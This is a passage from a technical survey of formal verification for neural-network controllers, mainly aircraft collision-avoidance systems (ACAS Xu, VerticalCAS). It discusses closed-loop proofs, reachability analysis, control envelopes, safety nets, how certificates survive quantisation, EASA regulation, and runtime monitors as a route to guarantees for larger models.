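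Afzal addresses this by changing the property. The other classifiers first label the original picture, and the network may then give any of their accepted labels throughout the region around it. On the same digit network, this reduced false positives to 22 of 682 counterexamples, or 3.2%.

The number of pictures with a proof rose only from 294 to 307, so in most cases where the original counterexample was false, the verifier could find another that violated the new property too. The new property also carries a risk, because it allows the network to answer 9 for an altered picture that is clearly a 4 if the original could be a 4 or a 9.

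False positives matter more in a CEGIS loop because the loop trains on the counterexamples. If an altered 0 now looks like a 6, repairing the network's answer teaches it to score 0 at least as high as 6. Each such repair helps the network satisfy the formula but moves it away from the answer a person would give.

Afzal also defines properties that take the network's confidence into account. One ignores wrong answers below a chosen confidence, such as 80%. It would allow a picture of a horse to be labeled "deer" with 24% confidence after a small change. A stricter property rules out large drops in confidence even when the label stays the same. In one case, a small change to a picture of a deer reduced the network's confidence from 94% to 27%, but the label was still "deer". This picture satisfies ordinary robustness but fails the stricter property.

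## Studies of whole systems: from a certified network to its behaviour in use

The robot and aircraft rules in the previous section each concern a single output of the network, but in use each output affects the next input. When the aircraft turns as advised, the other aircraft (the intruder) appears at a new distance and bearing, and a second later the network runs again. A network and the system it controls form a *closed loop*, and a collision can occur even if the network satisfies every property on the list.

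ACAS Xu switches between its 45 networks according to the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft are at the same altitude. Suppose the network it uses after "strong left" always outputs "strong right", and the one it uses after "strong right" always outputs "strong left". Neither ever outputs "clear of conflict", so both satisfy the rule that forbids that advice when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Used in turn, they would steer the aircraft 3 degrees one way and then 3 degrees back, so it would fly almost straight towards the intruder.

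### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the loop formed by these 45 networks and two aircraft. They assumed ideal conditions, under which a system meant for real conditions should at least be safe. The sensors are exact, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. The aircraft with the system follows all advice immediately, turning at 1.5 degrees per second for a weak turn and 3 for a strong one.

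Their method changes the system slightly by grouping positions into squares of, say, 500 feet, speeds into steps of 100 feet per second and headings into steps of 1.5 degrees, and giving the networks one representative value for each group. The networks then receive only finitely many inputs, so the program can run the networks on those inputs instead of proving anything about their layers.

The search starts from every possible near mid-air collision, which Bak and Tran define as two aircraft at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. The steps above divide these states into 1,267,200 groups. For each group and each piece of advice, the program calculates exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. It then runs the networks on those earlier states and keeps only the states where the networks would have given that advice. For example, if a weak left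 turn would lead to a collision but the networks output "strong right", that path is impossible and the program drops it.

The program repeats this second by second. If a path leads back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, an ordinary encounter can end in a collision. If every path ends before reaching that distance, the rounded version of the system is safe. Bak and Tran also prove that repeatedly halving the rounding steps must eventually give either a proof for the rounded version or a collision in the original system.

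The program usually found a collision in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed these encounters on the original system, without rounding, the aircraft again came too close. The results varied when they restricted the speeds.

| Speeds covered (feet per second) | Result |
|---|---|
| Own aircraft 100–1,200, intruder 0–1,200 | Collisions in the original system |
| Own aircraft 950–1,000, any intruder speed | Collision in the original system at 964.1 |
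| Own aircraft 1,000–1,200, any intruder speed | Rounded version safe |
| Own aircraft 200, intruder 185 | Rounded version safe |

The proof in the third row covered 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. But 1,000 feet per second is about 680 miles per hour, faster than airliners normally cruise, so this range has little practical use. Both proofs apply only to a system that rounds its inputs in the same way.

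Some of the collisions look hard to avoid. In one, a fast intruder comes into range and the slow aircraft cannot get out of the way in time, although the system immediately orders a turn. The system causes another collision by turning the aircraft back when it is already moving clear of the intruder's path.

A third collision develops over 159 seconds. A few seconds before the end, the advice switches from "weak left" to "strong right", just as the intruder's bearing jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision. The jump resembles the heading problem in Muraro's properties.

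### Why simulation missed most of these cases

Bak and Tran also ran random simulations under the same ideal conditions, in batches of 1.5 million encounters. When both aircraft were at the same altitude, a batch averaged 17 collisions, or about one in 88,000 encounters. When their altitudes were converging, the average was 0.07, or about one in 21 million.

The collisions found by random simulation also came from a narrow range of speeds. In 150 million simulations at the same altitude, the fastest aircraft to collide with an intruder was flying at 452 feet per second. The backward search found one at 882 feet per second. An engineer who relied on the simulations might have concluded that aircraft flying faster than 500 feet per second were safe.

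The simulations are still useful when the rate is low. Developers of collision-avoidance systems usually compare the number of near collisions with and without the system, and a system that prevents most of them is worth having even if it causes a few. The simulations estimate how often collisions happen, while the proof establishes whether one can ever happen.

### Following the system forwards

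Most other closed-loop methods start from the beginning of an encounter. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) explains that *reachability analysis* determines whether a system can ever get from one state to another, undesirable one. For a neural controller, a tool typically encloses all the starting states in a simple shape. It bounds the network's output over that shape, uses the equations of motion to find a shape that contains every possible next state, and repeats the process from the new shape. If none of the shapes touches the unsafe region, the system is safe for the period those steps cover.

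Each shape is usually a little too large, and the next step starts from it, so the excess accumulates. The method therefore works best for small starting regions and short periods. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual comparison in which five tools tried 12 such problems. In one, a car follows another that suddenly slows down. The gap is between 79 and 100 metres at the start, the following car's speed varies by only 0.2 metres per second, and the tools have to show that the gap stays safe for 5 seconds, which is much shorter than the journey a driver would want the guarantee to cover.

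An earlier study used forward analysis to prove that HorizontalCAS, the simpler system Muraro worked with, avoids collisions at fixed speeds. The proof took 227 hours of processor time, according to Bak and Tran. Their backward search handled the larger ACAS Xu networks at the same speeds in 60.6 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors, or about two hours of processor time. The forward method has the advantage that it can allow for inexact sensors, inexact turns and slow pilots.

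### Turning a proof about control into a property of the network

A third approach proves safety without following the system through time. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents a version called VerSAILLE. It starts with a *control envelope*, a list of the actions allowed in each state, and a proof that any controller that stays within the list is safe indefinitely. Control engineers have already published such proofs for several kinds of system. The remaining step is to show that the network outputs only allowed actions, which a network verifier can check because it is a property of individual outputs.

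Their running example is a car approaching another that drives at a constant speed. Suppose the car closes the gap at w metres per second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and chooses a new action every second. It needs w²/10 metres to stop closing the gap, so a state is safe if the gap is larger than that. At w = 10, this distance is 10 metres. Full braking is always allowed, but keeping the same speed for the next second uses up another 10 metres, so that action is allowed only if the gap is more than 20 metres.

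The property for the network is then:

if gap > w²/10 now, the network's action must leave gap > w²/10 one second later

If a verifier proves this for every gap and speed, each action leads from one safe state to another, so the car never hits the one in front. The same proof covers a journey of any length.

Ordinary network verifiers cannot handle this property because w² is not linear. Teuber and colleagues therefore built Mosaic, which replaces each curve with straight pieces that enclose it and passes the resulting linear problems to the verifier nnenum. Some of the counterexamples nnenum returns are spurious, so a second solver checks the original formula in the region around each counterexample where the network is linear, with only the network's inputs as variables.

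They applied this to VerticalCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend. It has a separate network, with 270 ReLUs, for each previous piece of advice. The test covered every state of the encounter from 6 to 40 seconds ahead, provided the intruder flew level.

| Previous advice | Result | Regions with counterexamples | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | – | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | Safe | – | 0.28 |
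| Descend, at least 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 |
| Climb, at least 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 |

In one counterexample, the aircraft is climbing as instructed when the network's advice changes from climb to descend. Six seconds later, the two aircraft are too close.

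Even the two "safe" results are narrow. Teuber and colleagues left out the advice "clear of conflict", as in the original envelope, so the proofs do not cover encounters in which the network wrongly gives that advice. When they let the intruder climb or descend, they found counterexamples for these two networks as well, using a partial search.

### What the proofs assume about the world

Every closed-loop proof replaces the aircraft or car with equations. In the example above, the equations assume that the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared. On a wet road it might manage only 4, and if it were closing at 10 metres per second, it would need 12.5 metres rather than 10 to slow to the speed of the car in front. With a gap of 11 metres, the car would satisfy the formula and still crash. It could also crash if the car in front braked, which the model assumes never happens.

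The usual remedy is to include a range of possible errors in the model. If the radar can overstate the gap by up to 2 metres, the network can be allowed to keep its speed only when the radar shows more than 22 metres. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues describe a problem that adds an unknown error of up to 0.0001 to a vehicle's acceleration. Teuber and colleagues treated wind similarly in a study of an airship. Their controller flew very well on average, but the analysis showed that unlikely gusts made it unsafe in large parts of its range.

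The limit on the error is an assumption that engineers have to base on measurements or flight tests, and a verifier cannot check whether they chose it well. A larger limit makes the guarantee more trustworthy but harder to prove, because the network then has to be safe under larger errors.

Results also depend on how time is modelled. Bak and Tran check for collisions once per second. If two aircraft fly towards each other at 1,200 feet per second each, the distance between them shrinks by 2,400 feet between checks, so they could cross the 1,000-foot collision zone without being in it at either check. They write that a standard technique would close this gap by enlarging the sets of states to cover the time between checks. In the 2025 comparison, the tool immrax modelled the controllers as reacting continuously, while the other tools updated them at fixed intervals, and this led to different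 results on two of the 12 problems.

### Keeping a table of the network's mistakes

Another response to the unsafe networks is to correct them in use. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, combine a network with the lookup table it was meant to replace. They run the network on every entry in the table and store the entries it gets wrong. The deployed system first looks for each input in this short list and runs the network only if the input isn't there.

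The best networks, with three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 units each, reproduced at least 97% of the table. The combined system for horizontal advice was almost a thousand times smaller than the full table. The smaller size matters because one of the newest flight computers has 512 megabytes of memory, too little for even a heavily reduced ACAS Xu table.

An earlier version of the method divided part of the input space into 304,000 boxes and used a formal verifier to try to prove that the network agreed with the table throughout each box. Boxes without a proof went into the stored list. A timeout in this design only makes the list longer, whereas in a training loop it can prevent certification.

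Christensen and colleagues check the grid points instead of whole boxes, so their guarantee doesn't cover inputs between the points unless the system first rounds its inputs to the grid. A network that agrees with the table may also be unsafe because the table itself may be unsafe. Teuber and colleagues cite earlier work which proved that the original proposal for ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu, was unsafe in some situations, and a perfect copy of it would be unsafe in the same situations.

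### When the network changes after the proof

The network on board is rarely the one that the verifier checked. Engineers convert it to another file format, store its weights with fewer digits (*quantisation*), remove weights that seem unimportant (*pruning*) or train it further on new data (*fine-tuning*). The certificate no longer applies after any of these steps, except a perfectly faithful conversion.

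Sometimes an engineer can show in advance that a property will survive. The small network from the first sections satisfies "if −2 ≤ x ≤ 0, then N(x) ≤ 0" with room to spare, since its highest output there is −2. Suppose rounding changes each of its seven weights and biases by up to 0.25. The second hidden unit stays off, because its input was at most −1 and rises by at most 0.75. The first unit's output was at least 4, so it is now at least 3.25. The new output is therefore at most

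2.25 − 0.75 × 3.25 ≈ −0.19

and the property still holds. One calculation covers every network within 0.25 of the original. The wider range that starts at −41/17 leaves no such room.

For deep networks, such calculations soon become too pessimistic, because each layer can enlarge the errors of the one before. It is then simpler to run the verifier again on the changed network, though part of the old proof may still help. If the verifier recorded how it split the problem into cases, it can start with the same cases and test whether each one is still impossible. It then needs to split only the cases it can no longer rule out. But the combinations of hidden units that Elsaleh and colleagues record cannot simply be reused, because a combination that was impossible with the old weights may be possible with the new ones.

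Earlier sections gave an example of each outcome. CAISAR's change to the ACAS Xu network files left every verdict the same, but Pulina and Tacchella sometimes lost a bound after retraining. CAISAR's change was designed to preserve the network's function, while retraining altered the weights, so fine-tuning is more likely than a change like CAISAR's to break a property. Neither example shows how often either kind of change does so.

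In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) treats these changes as a separate stage of development. It distinguishes the *trained model* from the *inference model*, the version that runs on the aircraft. The developer has to list the properties that the changes should preserve and verify that no conversion or optimisation has damaged them. EASA expects this to require special methods, such as formal methods. If a change affects the network's behaviour, the network has to go back through the checks on the training process.

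### What an aviation regulator asks for

EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises a report on formal verification that the agency published with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace in April 2023. The partners tested formal methods on a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last, for use in maintenance on the ground. They concluded that these methods can help to assess whether a network is stable and robust and behaves as intended, but that the tools need to handle larger networks before they are ready for general use.

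In its 2024 concept paper, EASA calls formal methods promising for showing robustness but adds that they appear to be limited to "local evaluations", meaning small regions around particular inputs. It suggests using an optimisation solver to find inputs that mislead the network, adding them to the training data and retraining. This is essentially the loop described in the earlier sections, but EASA does not require it to end with a proof.

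Even a perfect proof would answer only some of the regulator's questions. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) lists the questions that an authority might ask a developer. The table shows what a certificate can contribute to answering some of them.

| Question for the developer | Contribution of a formal certificate |
|---|---|
| What is the system for, and where should nobody use it? | States a domain but does not justify it |
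| Are the training data representative and correctly labelled? | None |
| Does the model perform its function and stay robust? | Direct evidence, but only for the stated properties |
| Can people understand, override and recover from its outputs? | None |
| How will the operator notice that conditions have changed? | The precondition can serve as a limit for monitoring |

Much of this is still at the proposal stage. EASA published a first set of detailed rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes it as the first of two steps. EASA says, in statements quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, that the second step will connect these general rules to existing aviation law. For now, it intends to limit how critical an AI system's task may be and to forbid networks from learning while in operation. Updates would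 have to follow a controlled, documented process. This suits formal certificates, which could not be renewed fast enough if weights changed in flight.

In June 2026, EASA released a draft of its next concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human supervision. ED-324, an industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, is still in development. *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, a 2026 talk on the standard at the DATE conference, predicts that formal methods will play a large role in showing that such systems are safe.

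Christensen and colleagues report that machine learning has so far fitted into the existing approval process for less critical systems, up to level C on a scale where A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. They write that the standard methods are not enough above that level.

### Large general-purpose models

Some researchers want similar guarantees for much more capable AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI systems may soon be at least as safety-critical as today's critical infrastructure and should meet standards at least as strict. Developers would have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in the safety of any system above some level of risk or capability. The proposal has the same parts as a closed-loop proof: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves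 the system meets the specification within the model.

One objection is that harm is hard to express as a formula. Aviation can define it unusually simply, as a distance in feet, yet the formulas in the previous section still went wrong. Nobody has a comparable definition for "do not give dangerous advice". A possible reply is to start with tasks where engineers already use numerical limits, such as controlling machinery, and to claim no guarantee elsewhere. This makes the proposal more realistic but excludes most uses of general-purpose models.

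The other objection is that the networks verified so far are small. Teuber and colleagues place their networks of 270 ReLUs at the limit of what verifiers can handle for properties that cover a network's whole input range, and even the largest network in the verification contest is far smaller than the language models in wide use.

Verifying the network may not be necessary, though. The formula that defines the allowed actions in a control envelope can also run as a monitor, which checks each action just before the system carries it out. For the car, the monitor would compare two numbers, whether the network had ten units or a trillion parameters. If the action fails the check, the car brakes. The guarantee then depends on the model of the car and on a safe action always being available. For many of the tasks that people give to general-purpose models, nobody has yet defined a comparable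 model or a safe action.
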